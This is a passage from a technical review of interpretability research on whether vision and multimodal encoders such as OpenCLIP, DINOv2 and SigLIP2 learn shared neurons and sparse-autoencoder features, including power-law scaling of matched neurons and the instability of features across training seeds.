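In the other two families, the models of different sizes are less independent of one another. Yang and colleagues trained their 5-billion-parameter Pixio model first, then distilled the smaller ones from it by training each to imitate the large model. The base and large versions of *DINOv2* (2023) are also distilled. The four smaller OpenCLIP models therefore give the clearest test of the effect of size, because each was trained separately.

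### How the number of shared neurons grows

Dravid and colleagues fitted the number of Rosetta neurons, $R$, with a power law:

$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two matched models, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants estimated from the data. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the law is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. For the vision models, the slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the lines had an $R^2$ of around 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

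With an exponent of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give $10^{0.6}\approx 4$ times as many shared ones, so the fraction of neurons that have a match falls to about 40% of what it was. With an exponent of 0.5 it would fall to 32%, and with 0.7 to 50%. Over the fifteenfold increase from the smallest models to the largest, an exponent of 0.6 implies about five times as many shared neurons and a matched fraction about a third as large.

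The near-perfect fit is weak evidence, because a line with two adjustable constants will pass close to three or five points on almost any smooth, rising curve. A fifteenfold range is also too narrow to distinguish a power law from other kinds of slow growth. The similar slopes are better evidence, because the encoders were trained in different ways, by matching captions, imitating their own outputs and filling in missing pixels.

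In a stricter count, the researchers took diffusion neurons with a partner in OpenCLIP and kept only those that also had a partner in DINOv2, or in Pixio. These neurons recur in three networks, each with a different training objective. Their number also grew as a power of size, with an exponent below 1.

All these matches are between models of similar size. The study counts the shared neurons at each size but does not track individual neurons across sizes, so it does not show whether a neuron shared by the smallest OpenCLIP model and its partner has a counterpart in the next larger OpenCLIP model. Because the share of matching neurons falls with size, a larger network as a whole need not resemble other networks more closely. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.08) between the size of 162 models and how universal their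 representations were.

### Checks on the count

A larger network offers more candidates for every match, which could by itself increase the number of matches. To rule this out, Dravid and colleagues ran the two chance baselines described earlier, untrained networks and shuffled inputs, at different sizes. The baselines produced few matches, and the number did not increase systematically with network size. The team also loosened the matching rule to require only that each neuron be among the other's few most similar neurons. This gave more pairs, but the exponents stayed in a narrow range below 1.

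Their test with real and generated images is also useful because it compares the smallest OpenCLIP model directly with a DINOv2 model, without a generator in between. The two figures given earlier, about 93% as many matches and an overlap of about 0.8, imply that about 86% of the matches found with real images were also found with generated ones. Distortions in the generated images therefore probably have little effect on the count at this size. The researchers did not report the same test for larger models.

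They also found OpenCLIP's shared neurons at many depths in the network, with no profile common to all sizes. In ViT-L/14, a large part of them were in the early layers, so some of the growth may come from additional neurons for edges and textures. A separate exponent for late layers would be more informative about concept neurons, but they report only one exponent for each whole curve.

### Matched neurons become easier to describe

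The second main result concerns what the neurons respond to. For each OpenCLIP size, Dravid and colleagues drew five groups of 100 matched neurons and five groups of 100 unmatched ones. They showed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, the 20 pictures that most activated each neuron, with maps of where in each picture the neuron was active. GPT-5.4 then judged whether a single visual feature explained the neuron's activity in all 20.

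As the models grew, more of the matched neurons and fewer of the unmatched ones were judged monosemantic. The researchers call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect. They also found it in DINOv2 and the diffusion models.

GPT-5.4 was instructed to accept striped patterns, curved edges and glossy surfaces as single features when judging whether a neuron was monosemantic, even if the objects in the pictures differed. Neurons for stripes and for Spider-Man can both count as monosemantic under this rule, so the rise does not mean that larger OpenCLIP models share more neurons for people or places.

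To check GPT-5.4 as a judge, the researchers tested it on 500 random neurons from the smallest OpenCLIP model, in five groups of 100. After seeing a neuron's top 20 pictures, GPT-5.4 had to distinguish the next five most activating pictures from five weakly activating ones. Its accuracy was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Of the pictures it identified as strongly activating, 86% were, but it missed about 30% of the strongly activating pictures.

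This task is fairly easy because the two kinds of picture come from far apart in the neuron's activation range. It tests whether GPT-5.4 can work out what a neuron responds to, whereas in the main experiment GPT-5.4 judged whether the neuron responds to one thing or several. Random mistakes would make the matched and unmatched groups look more alike, so they cannot explain a gap that widens with model size. A preference for features that are easy to name could explain some of it, if matched neurons in larger models respond to things that are easier to name.

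GPT-5.4 also called more neurons monosemantic when shown only their top two pictures than when shown 50, since a second meaning has less chance to appear in two pictures. The gap between matched and unmatched neurons stayed about the same regardless of the number of pictures.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, since they could give more features a neuron of their own. They found no such improvement in individual units. This is consistent with the finding that matched neurons become more monosemantic as networks grow, because matched neurons make up a shrinking share of the network. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a small network's neurons are matched, and that 60% of these are monosemantic, compared with 40% of the rest. The average is 42%. In a network ten times larger, 4% of neurons are matched. If 80% of these are monosemantic,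 compared with 38% of the rest, the average falls to just under 40%, even though a larger share of the matched neurons is monosemantic.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both results with a mathematical model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. It starts from a network with $N$ neurons and more than $N$ features worth representing. The features are ranked by importance, which stands for how much the network's loss falls when it can read the feature clearly. Importance drops with rank $r$ as

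$$w_r = C\,r^{-\beta},\qquad \beta>1$$

With $\beta=2$, for example, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first.

Each neuron's activation is a weighted sum of features plus noise. A feature's isolation score $s_r$ is calculated for the neuron that carries the feature most cleanly. It is the part of that neuron's variance that comes from the feature, divided by the part that comes from everything else. A score of 1 means the feature accounts for half the variance, and a score of 9 means it accounts for 90%.

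A higher score makes the feature easier to read from that neuron. After rescaling, the neuron gives the feature's value plus an error with variance $1/s_r$. If the feature and the error are both normally distributed and the feature has variance 1, reading the neuron reduces the uncertainty about the feature to a variance of $1/(1+s_r)$ and provides $\tfrac12\log(1+s_r)$ of information. Raising the score from 0 to 1 therefore adds as much information as raising it from 1 to 3, or from 3 to 7, so the same increase in score adds less information when the score is already high.

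The network also has a limited budget for isolation. Normalisation keeps the average variance of its neurons within a fixed bound, and every neuron contains at least a little noise. It follows that the scores of all the features together cannot exceed a constant $\kappa$ times $N$. The best allocation is the one that maximises

$$\sum_r w_r\log(1+s_r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r s_r\le \kappa N$$

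At the optimum, a little more isolation must be worth equally much for every feature that receives any. Otherwise the network could do better by moving some from one feature to another. The value of a little more isolation is the derivative of the sum, $C r^{-\beta}/(1+s_r)$, so this quantity must be the same for all of them. Let $r_0$ be the rank at which the score reaches zero. There the quantity equals $C r_0^{-\beta}$, and setting the two equal gives

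$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0$$

Features ranked below $r_0$ get no isolation and remain in superposition. To add up the scores, one can treat rank as a continuous quantity and integrate from 1 to $r_0$. The total has to equal the budget:

$$\frac{r_0^{\beta}-\beta r_0}{\beta-1}+1=\kappa N$$

In a large network the $r_0^\beta$ term dominates, so $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. In the model, a feature is matchable if its score is at least $\tau$, a threshold greater than 1. Such a feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance, so two matchable features cannot share a neuron. The last matchable feature has rank $r_0(1+\tau)^{-1/\beta}$, which also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. A growth exponent $1/\beta$ of 0.6 corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 1.67.

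The isolation score also determines how well two networks match. If a feature has the same score $s$ in both, and the other contents of the two neurons are unrelated, the neurons' correlation is $s/(1+s)$. The table shows this correlation for $\beta=2$ and $\kappa=1$, where the budget formula simplifies to $N=(r_0-1)^2$. The cut-off $r_0$ is 101 for 10,000 neurons and 1,001 for a million.

| Rank of feature | Score, 10,000 neurons | Correlation | Score, 1,000,000 neurons | Correlation |
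|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 0.99 | 10,019 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 156 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hundred times as many neurons give only about ten times as many clean features, because much of the larger network's capacity also goes to making the top features cleaner. Under the model's assumptions, the number of features worth representing grows at least as fast as the number of neurons, so the neurons without a clean feature have to represent more and more of the remaining features. The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to look for this polarisation.

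The polarisation result supports the model more than the exponent does, because nobody measured $\beta$ separately for OpenCLIP and some value of $\beta$ will fit any exponent between 0 and 1. In simulations, the matching procedure recovered the predicted exponents for values of $\beta$ from 1.5 to 3. But the researchers had built the predicted isolation scores into the simulated neurons, so the simulations verify the algebra and the matching but don't test whether real training allocates neurons this way.

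Other work gives some support to the assumption that networks remain short of neurons however large they become. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that when features in toy networks shared dimensions heavily, the loss fell roughly as a power of the network's width, whatever the frequencies of the features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a comparison between such a toy model, which predicts an exponent of 1, and real language models, where the exponent was 0.91. It cautions that this agreement does not identify what causes the trend throughout the network. The comparison also did not include image encoders.

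The assumption that both networks learned from similar data, and so rank features in about the same order, is harder to accept for OpenCLIP. LAION-2B contains huge numbers of captioned pictures of celebrities and products, while ImageNet consists of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A feature near the top of OpenCLIP's ranking may therefore be far down a pMF model's ranking, or absent from it.

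### The DINOv3 exception

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, does not follow the power law. When Dravid and colleagues matched it with diffusion models, the number of shared neurons did not rise steadily with size. They suspect that a change in training is the cause. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the features of individual patches deteriorated in large models trained for a long time, and it introduces a step called Gram anchoring to prevent this. If $X$ holds one row of features for each patch of a picture, the Gram matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every pair of rows. Gram anchoring pushes this matrix towards the one from an earlier stage of training.

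It is less clear how this would disturb single neurons. Rotating all the rows of $X$ together leaves $XX^{\top}$ unchanged, so the added constraint does not tie any feature to a particular neuron. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that Gram anchoring preserves the relations between patches but allows the feature vectors to change. It also found that the effects of anchoring depend on model size, which could help explain an irregular trend.

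Distillation is a less likely cause. According to Yang and colleagues, the second-largest DINOv3 model is a distilled version of the largest, but DINOv2 and Pixio also include distilled models and follow the law. Training the same models with and without Gram anchoring and matching both sets would test directly whether Gram anchoring is the cause. Until someone does that, it remains possible that a CLIP-style model with additional training objectives would depart from OpenCLIP's curve in the same way, because the capacity model accounts for the objective only through each feature's importance.

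### What the model implies for people, places and brands

Dravid and colleagues do not apply their model to celebrities, countries or companies. The following inference applies their equations to two CLIP-style models that learned from similar captions.

The importance of a feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $r$ is its rank. For the least important feature that has a clean neuron, $r^{\beta}$ grows in proportion to $N$, the number of neurons in the network, so its importance is proportional to $1/N$. A concept that is a tenth as important as another therefore needs a network with about ten times as many neurons before it has one to itself, whatever the value of $\beta$.

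If a concept's importance depended only on how many captions mention it, that number could be used to estimate the network size at which its neuron appears. Suppose a person must be mentioned in at least 150,000 captions to get a neuron in the smallest networks of the study. In the largest networks, which have about 15 times as many neurons, 10,000 captions would then be enough. Very famous people, large countries and global brands should have matched units at every size, with higher correlations in larger models. Minor politicians, small towns and regional supermarket chains should have them only in large models, or in no existing model, although a linear probe might still detect these concepts.

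However, the number of captions is an imperfect measure of importance. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that CLIP models' performance on a concept rises linearly with the logarithm of its frequency in the training data. But *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between a category's frequency and accuracy, and its models did well on some rare categories. The results may differ partly because the first study averaged concepts of similar frequency, which shows the trend but hides the variation among individual concepts. Both studies measured whether a model recognises a concept, which it can do without a dedicated unit.

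The model also treats features as unrelated. In the captions, however, British subjects are also European subjects, and some of the original CLIP models had no UK neuron even though they all had an Australian one. A more realistic model would have to let a broad neuron represent part of what a narrower one would, which would make it harder to predict the order in which places get neurons.

Results from language models give some support to the idea that shared neurons for rarer concepts appear in larger models. In Pythia, a family of models trained on the same mixture of text, the shared neurons' strongest responses shifted towards code and mathematics as the models grew. A random sample of the other neurons did not shift this way. Dravid and colleagues did not run an equivalent test for vision, such as sorting OpenCLIP's shared neurons by how often their subjects occur in LAION-2B.

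### Where the 2021 concept neurons would fall

Every match in the scaling curves includes a neuron from a diffusion model, and none of the curves pairs one CLIP-style model with another. At the three smaller sizes, the diffusion model was trained only on ImageNet. A multimodal Spider-Man neuron would therefore probably count as unmatched, as it would have with the GANs in the 2023 study.

A match for such a neuron is even less likely in the stricter three-way counts, which also require a partner in DINOv2 or Pixio. Pixio is especially unlikely to provide a match for a brand neuron. Yang and colleagues collected 2 billion pictures from the web, found that product photographs and pages of text dominated them, and deliberately reduced both to give the model more varied scenes. This also removed many of the pictures that show logos and brand names.

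The researchers did not select the generated pictures to show celebrities, logos or written names, and this also affects the judgement of selectivity. If few or none of the pictures showed Donald Trump, the 20 that most activated a Trump neuron might include men in suits, flags and microphones, and GPT-5.4 could reasonably have called that neuron polysemantic. The decline in monosemantic neurons in the unmatched group is therefore weak evidence that OpenCLIP's person, place and brand neurons become less selective with size.

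A better test could use existing models. Sun and colleagues list two pairs of OpenAI and OpenCLIP models, one with image encoders of 86 million parameters each and the other with 304 million each. Matching neurons within each pair by their responses to photographs, drawings and written names would show whether the larger pair shares more concept neurons.

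## Matching features learned by sparse autoencoders

Many neurons in CLIP's transformers respond to several unrelated things, so pairing neurons can miss concepts that two models share. To get around this, a researcher can train a sparse autoencoder on each model and pair the autoencoders' features instead.

A feature learned by a sparse autoencoder is a direction in activation space, not a neuron. If a CLIP feature for Italy matches a SigLIP feature for Italy, both models have a direction for Italy, but either or both may not have an Italy neuron.

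Researchers match features across models by comparing how the features respond to the same pictures, as in neuron matching. They cannot compare the features' directions, because each model has its own activation space, often with a different number of dimensions. Comparing directions works only for two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model.

The method also relies on a second trained network, the autoencoder, to find each model's features. If the method finds an Italy feature in CLIP but not in SigLIP, SigLIP may lack the concept, or its autoencoder may have missed it.

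### Twenty-one encoders on the same pictures

The broadest comparison so far, *Explaining How Visual, Textual and Multimodal Encoders Share Concepts* (Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne, 2025), covers 21 encoders. It includes three caption-trained families, each with an image encoder and a text encoder: OpenAI's CLIP, Google's SigLIP2 and Apple's DFN. DFN was trained on 2 billion image-caption pairs filtered from 12.8 billion collected from the web. The visual-only models were DINOv2 and two classifiers, a vision transformer (ViT) and MambaVision, whose architecture differs partly from ViT's. The text-only models were BERT and DeBERTa.

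CLIP, SigLIP2 and DFN were each trained by a different company on a different dataset, and SigLIP2 also had a different training objective. A feature that all three share therefore does not depend on OpenAI's private dataset, although the datasets may overlap.

Cornet and colleagues mainly used 118,287 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with human-written captions. They recomputed the averages on 61,642 image-text pairs from LAION-2B and 8,189 pictures of flowers, but did not repeat the study of individual features.

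They trained a TopK autoencoder on the output of each transformer block, with eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions (8,192 for the large CLIP). During training, the autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. For the comparison, they used each feature's value before this cut, and only for the vector that represents the whole picture or caption. The comparison therefore does not depend on where in a picture a feature responds, unlike those in the Rosetta neuron studies.

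For feature $i$ of model A, they computed its Pearson correlation with every feature of model B over all the pictures and kept the highest:

$$\rho_i^{A\to B}=\max_j\ \text{corr}(f_i^A,f_j^B)$$

To compare whole models, they averaged these values, weighting each feature by its total activation over the dataset, $S_i=\sum_x f_i(x)$:

$$\text{wMPPC}^{A\to B}=\frac{\sum_i S_i\,\rho_i^{A\to B}}{\sum_i S_i}$$

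The name stands for weighted max pairwise Pearson correlation. Features with high total activation tended to have better matches, so the weighting raises the average. Between CLIP and SigLIP2, the correlation of $S_i$ with $\rho_i$ was 0.36. The rule is looser than mutual nearest neighbours, because many CLIP features can have the same best match. The result also depends on which model comes first.

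The table gives the averages for the features of the large CLIP image encoder.

| CLIP compared with | Trained on | COCO, all layers | COCO, last layer | LAION, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, image encoder | Captioned pictures | 0.446 | 0.278 | 0.228 |
| DFN, image encoder | Captioned pictures | 0.489 | 0.265 | 0.215 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 0.486 | 0.208 | 0.129 |
| ViT classifier | Labelled pictures | 0.444 | 0.232 | 0.172 |
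| MambaVision | Labelled pictures | not computed | 0.215 | not computed |
| BERT (reading the captions) | Text | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.158 |

Over all layers, CLIP's features match DINOv2's better than they match SigLIP2's, but in the last layer they match SigLIP2's better. Early layers probably contain the edges and textures that any vision model needs, while training on captions makes more difference near the output. The concept neurons reported in 2021 were also in a last layer, though in a different kind of network.

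The caption-trained models have a modest advantage on COCO and a larger one on LAION's web pictures, where CLIP's average matching score with SigLIP2 is nearly twice its average with DINOv2. On LAION, CLIP's image features also match the features of BERT, a text-only model, better than they match DINOv2's.

### Why the averages are so low

The average correlation of 0.278 between CLIP and SigLIP2 may understate how much they have in common, because even two autoencoders trained on the same base-size CLIP image encoder scored only 0.585 against each other. For base-size models, the average from CLIP to SigLIP2 was 0.353 in the last layer and 0.487 over all layers. Cornet and colleagues do not specify which layers the 0.585 covers. SigLIP2's score is about 60% of CLIP's score against itself if that figure covers the last layer, or about 83% if it covers all layers.

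Chance does not plausibly explain the matches. When the researchers shuffled the pictures, the score for the two CLIP autoencoders fell to 0.0125. But shuffling does not rule out trivial agreement. Two features that both respond somewhat more to indoor scenes would correlate in the real data even if one detects kitchens and the other detects beds.

An average also combines good and bad matches. Suppose that features with a tenth of the total activation have a match at 0.9, and the rest have one at 0.2. The average is $0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.2=0.27$, although the two models may share hundreds of features almost perfectly. The average would also be 0.27 if every feature had a match at 0.27. Cornet and colleagues do not publish the distribution of correlations, which is needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

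Two autoencoders may also divide a concept differently. One might have a single feature for trains while the other has separate features for steam, freight and high-speed trains. If these three types are equally common and all fairly rare, the best match for the single feature has a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, even though both models represent trains well.

### Features that CLIP shares with SigLIP2 and DFN

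To find what sets caption-trained models apart, Cornet and colleagues scored each CLIP feature by how much better it matches one group of models, $G$, than another group, $H$:

$$\Delta_i=S_i\left[\left(\min_{g\in G}\rho_i^{g}\right)^2-\left(\max_{h\in H}\rho_i^{h}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\rho_i^{g}$ is the feature's best correlation with any feature of model $g$. The minimum means a feature needs a good match in every model of the first group, and the maximum means one good match in the second group lowers its score. Squaring gives more weight to strong matches. Ignoring $S_i$, a feature with correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.20, while one with 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.08, although both pairs differ by 0.2.

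Group $G$ contained the image encoders of SigLIP2 and DFN, plus a second autoencoder trained on the same CLIP model from a different random seed. The second autoencoder helped filter out features that only one training run happened to produce. Group $H$ contained DINOv2, the ViT classifier and MambaVision. The researchers then looked at the pictures that most activated CLIP's top 81 features, or 1% of the total.

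Some of these features respond to a region of the world. One responds to elephants, zebras and giraffes, and another to pasta, lasagne and pizza. Features for zebras alone or pizza alone did not score highly. Stevens and colleagues had found country features in one CLIP transformer, and these results extend that finding to models from two other companies. They are the best numerical evidence so far that something like the 2021 region neurons recurs. However, "safari animals" would describe the first feature as well as "Africa" does, and nobody tested it on African cities or flags.

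Other features respond to things that look different but belong to one category. Some respond to children of a particular age in a particular situation, such as attending a birthday party, brushing their teeth or playing baseball. Some respond to a room of the house, so a sink, a toilet and a bath all activate the bathroom feature. Others cover a class of vehicle, such as trains, planes or boats. Several respond to pets doing something unusual, like wearing a tie or sitting on a laptop, but not to ordinary pictures of pets.

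Some features of this kind respond to grey, blurry, old-looking photographs. These photographs share visible properties, so it is less obvious why the visual-only models lack a close match. People often mention in captions that a photograph is old, which may be why caption-trained models learn a feature for it.

The most striking feature responds to horses, bicycles, skis, snowboards, surfboards and jet skis. Cornet and colleagues connect it with the English verb "to ride" and suggest that it relies solely on textual information. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the pictures may also share a visible similarity: people balancing on something outdoors. Testing the feature on pictures of people riding a bus, or of a bicycle leaning against a wall, would help distinguish the two explanations.

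Cornet and colleagues do not report how many of the 81 features belong to each type, or the correlation of any single feature. A high score means that a feature matches the caption-trained models better than the visual-only ones, but readers cannot tell whether its correlation with the caption-trained models is 0.9 or 0.5.

COCO could not reveal most of the families described in 2021. Its pictures show ordinary people and common objects, so there is little chance of finding a feature for a particular celebrity or company. Emotions appear only incidentally. The autoencoders were also trained on COCO, so SigLIP2's autoencoder was very unlikely to learn a feature for Donald Trump, even if SigLIP2 itself has a clear direction for him. The factor $S_i$ further lowers the scores of features for rare subjects. A feature with correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 but a tenth of the usual activation gets the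 same score as the 0.3 and 0.1 feature above. The researchers did not test whether the region features respond to written place names.

### The overlap with text-only models

If these features come from captions, a language model given the captions should have similar ones. Cornet and colleagues repeated the search with BERT and DeBERTa as group $G$, correlating CLIP's responses to each picture with the language models' responses to its caption. They again took the top 81 features and found much the same types, with 16 features appearing in both lists.

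Two random selections of 81 features out of 8,192 would share 0.8 features on average, so an overlap of 16 is about twenty times what chance would give. But the two lists are not independent, because both scores contain the same $S_i$ and subtract the same correlation with visual-only models. A very active feature that DINOv2 and the classifiers lack therefore has an advantage in both. A fairer baseline would compare features with similar values on those two terms.

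The result still supports the role of captions. BERT and DeBERTa never learned from pictures, so they can connect a steam train with a high-speed train only through language. CLIP's image encoder makes the same connection, which suggests that CLIP learned it from captions. However, Cornet and colleagues don't list regions or "to ride" among the types for the second search. If the "to ride" feature depended on the verb, we would expect it to have a good match in a language model.

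### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train a single set of features for several models at once, instead of training separate autoencoders and pairing their features afterwards. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) does this for the last layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a ViT classifier, using 6,144 features and ImageNet pictures.

Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into a list of feature values $Z$, and its own decoder $D^{(j)}$, which turns such a list back into activations. At every training step, the program picks one model at random and computes $Z$ from that model's activations alone. It then tries to reproduce the activations $A^{(j)}$ of all three models from this one list:

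$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j}\lVert A^{(j)}-Z\,D^{(j)}\rVert$$

Feature 12 thus has to help reproduce all three models, whichever of them supplied the list.

The researchers then counted how often each feature was active in each model. If $p_k^{(i)}$ is model $i$'s share of the occasions on which feature $k$ was active, the firing entropy of the feature for $M$ models is

$$-\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{i}p_k^{(i)}\log p_k^{(i)}$$

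The score is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all the models and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features scored the maximum, and a second group scored around 0.6. A feature that is equally common in two of the three models and absent from the third would score $\log 2/\log 3$, or 0.63, so the second group probably consists mostly of such features.

A feature can be active equally often in each model yet respond to different things. A stricter measure is how often a feature that was active in one model was active in all three for the same part of the same picture. For the hundred or so features that contributed most to the reconstruction, this happened 50–80% of the time. Averaged over more features, the rate was 34% for SigLIP, 33% for the classifier and 27% for DINOv2.

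Thasarathan and colleagues also looked for features that were active almost only in one model. DINOv2's included features for converging lines and the corners of boxes. One of SigLIP's responds to the shape of a star and to the word "star", or some of its letters, on a bottle cap and a sign. Another responds to musical instruments and written notes.

Of the features found so far in other laboratories' models, SigLIP's star feature is the closest parallel to the multimodal neurons reported in CLIP in 2021. It connects an object with its written name inside an image encoder, and the two models trained without captions do not share it. But it is a single example that the researchers found by eye, and it responds to only part of the word, so it may also respond to lettering in general. Because SigLIP was the only caption-trained model in the study, the experiment cannot show whether CLIP has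 the same feature.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) linked the models more tightly in *SPARC*. Their main experiment combined DINOv2 with the image and text encoders of a CLIP-style model trained on the DataComp dataset, using 8,192 shared features. For each picture and its text, the program adds up the three encoders' scores for every feature and selects the 64 features with the highest totals, which all three encoders must then use. The training objective also favors feature values from each encoder that can reproduce the other two encoders' activations.

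The test of whether a feature has the same meaning in two encoders compared the labels of the 50 pictures that activated it most in each. For each label, it counted the pictures with that label in each set of 50. Agreement is the sum of the smaller counts divided by the sum of the larger ones, so it is 1 if every label has the same count in both sets and 0 if the sets have no label in common.

They also trained versions without one or both of the links between the encoders.

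| Training | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Shared selection and cross-reconstruction | 0.80 |
| Shared selection only | 0.73 |
| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.17 |
| Universal sparse autoencoder | 0.22 |

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues present the 0.80 as a success, and it is one for their purpose, which is a common set of features for practical use. But it is weak evidence that the models developed the same features independently, because nearly all of the agreement comes from the shared selection, which partly guarantees it. If the program selects a feature for only 60 pictures, for example, each encoder's top 50 must come from those 60, so any two encoders share at least 40 pictures, however differently they respond. CLIP's scores also help decide which features are active for DINOv2.

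The universal autoencoder avoids this problem, since it computes each model's features from that model alone. But its encoders learned to produce feature values that also work for the other models, so each encoder is rather like a set of linear probes. Such an encoder could compute a Venice feature from a model that has only a canal neuron and an Italy neuron. Joint training can therefore show that several models contain the same information, which is the weakest form of recurrence, but is poor evidence that each model has a separate direction for the concept.

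Comparing the shared features with those of separately trained autoencoders provides a partial check. Thasarathan and colleagues found that 38% of the shared features had a fairly similar direction (a cosine above 0.5) in a separate autoencoder for the classifier, 26% in one for DINOv2 and 23% in one for SigLIP. They suggest that joint training discovers concepts that separate training may miss, but joint training may also create some of those concepts. The test used random vectors as its baseline. A second separate autoencoder for each model would have been more informative, because autoencoders trained separately on the same model often learn different features.

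The method does not force every feature to be shared, since some were specific to DINOv2 or SigLIP. A useful control would be to fit a shared dictionary to one trained and one untrained network. Any "universal" features would then have to come from the dictionary's training procedure or from simple properties of the images.

### Different seeds, different features

The most serious objection to matching features comes from research on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. It matched their features one to one and counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity between the matched features was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on the small model Pythia 160M,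 but only 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each.

Larger autoencoders shared a smaller fraction of their features. TopK autoencoders, the type that Cornet and colleagues used, also shared a smaller fraction than an older type did. Many of the unmatched features were still easy to interpret, so an autoencoder may omit a meaningful concept. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoder features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

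Failing to find a match is therefore weak evidence that models don't share a feature. Suppose CLIP, SigLIP2 and DFN all represent Brazil, but each autoencoder independently has only an even chance of learning a feature for it. A Brazil feature in the first CLIP autoencoder would then have counterparts in all three of the others (the second CLIP autoencoder, SigLIP2's and DFN's) only one time in eight. Cornet and colleagues' list of 81 features probably leaves out many that the models share. The matches they did find are less affected, because random differences between autoencoders would not make features from three companies' models agree.

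In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Many features appeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps partly because the test was looser, comparing only decoder directions, and the autoencoders were smaller. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

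Together, the unstable features occupied nearly the same part of the activation space in every run, but each run divided it differently. By analogy, one vision autoencoder might have features for England and Scotland, and another for British cities and British countryside. Both would contain the information about Britain, but no feature in one would closely match a feature in the other.

For caption-trained models, the best evidence on stability comes from Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained autoencoders on the final outputs of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, which predicts image patches and text in sequence. They compared runs with different seeds only for SigLIP2. The average similarity between runs was 0.16 over all 4,096 features, but 0.92 over the 512 most active features, which carried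 about 99% of the total activation.

The remaining features agree very little. If 512 features contribute 0.92 each, the other 3,584 must average roughly 0.05 for the overall figure to be 0.16. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that some of these rare features are meaningful, including ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. The stable features include ones for "red" and "two women".

Most of the concepts from 2021 are rare. In a collection like COCO, Spider-Man or a particular company's logo would be at least as rare as a yak. An autoencoder could probably represent them reliably only if its training pictures contained many examples. A good test of whether SigLIP2 has a Spider-Man feature would therefore be to train several autoencoders on pictures that often include him and count how many of them find one.

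Two features that closely match in direction may still do different things. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from DINOv2 or SigLIP, then separately removed its partner, learned by an autoencoder with a different seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used autoencoders with random directions.

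A formula from the same study explains why direction is not enough. At the layer where the features are, the squared difference between what they add, relative to what the first one adds, is

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the two directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activations across image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal strengths and $c=0.95$, the error is 0.20 if $\rho$ is 0.95, but 0.67 if $\rho$ is 0.70. Li's threshold was 0.25, so the first pair would pass and the second would fail. Two features can point the same way and still respond to different parts of a picture. Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 pictures, and more data might have produced better agreement.

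### Different directions for pictures and captions

Shared dictionaries that include a text encoder face a further difficulty. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder on the image outputs and another on the text outputs of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. They paired image features with text features based on how strongly the features responded to matching pictures and captions. They could then compare the features' directions because both encoders of a CLIP-style model produce vectors in the same space.

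In all four models, even pairs of features with a correlation above 0.8 usually pointed in clearly different directions. In CLIP, the image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 but a cosine of only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees.

If one autoencoder has to represent both pictures and captions, it can reconstruct them most accurately by using two features for baseball, one for each kind of input. That would help explain why Papadimitriou and colleagues found that most features in all four of their models are active almost exclusively for one kind of input. Their own explanation was that an autoencoder keeps only the strongest features, and a small difference between pictures and captions can determine which features are strongest.

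If a single direction must represent both features, the best one lies halfway between them. It misses a fraction $(1-q)/2$ of each feature's squared activation, where $q$ is the cosine between the two features. For baseball, this fraction is 21%. Lee and colleagues instead trained the two autoencoders separately and paired their features afterwards. With CLIP, this method ranked the right caption first for 16% of COCO pictures, compared with about 7% for the best method that aligned the features during training. It also reconstructed the activations more accurately.

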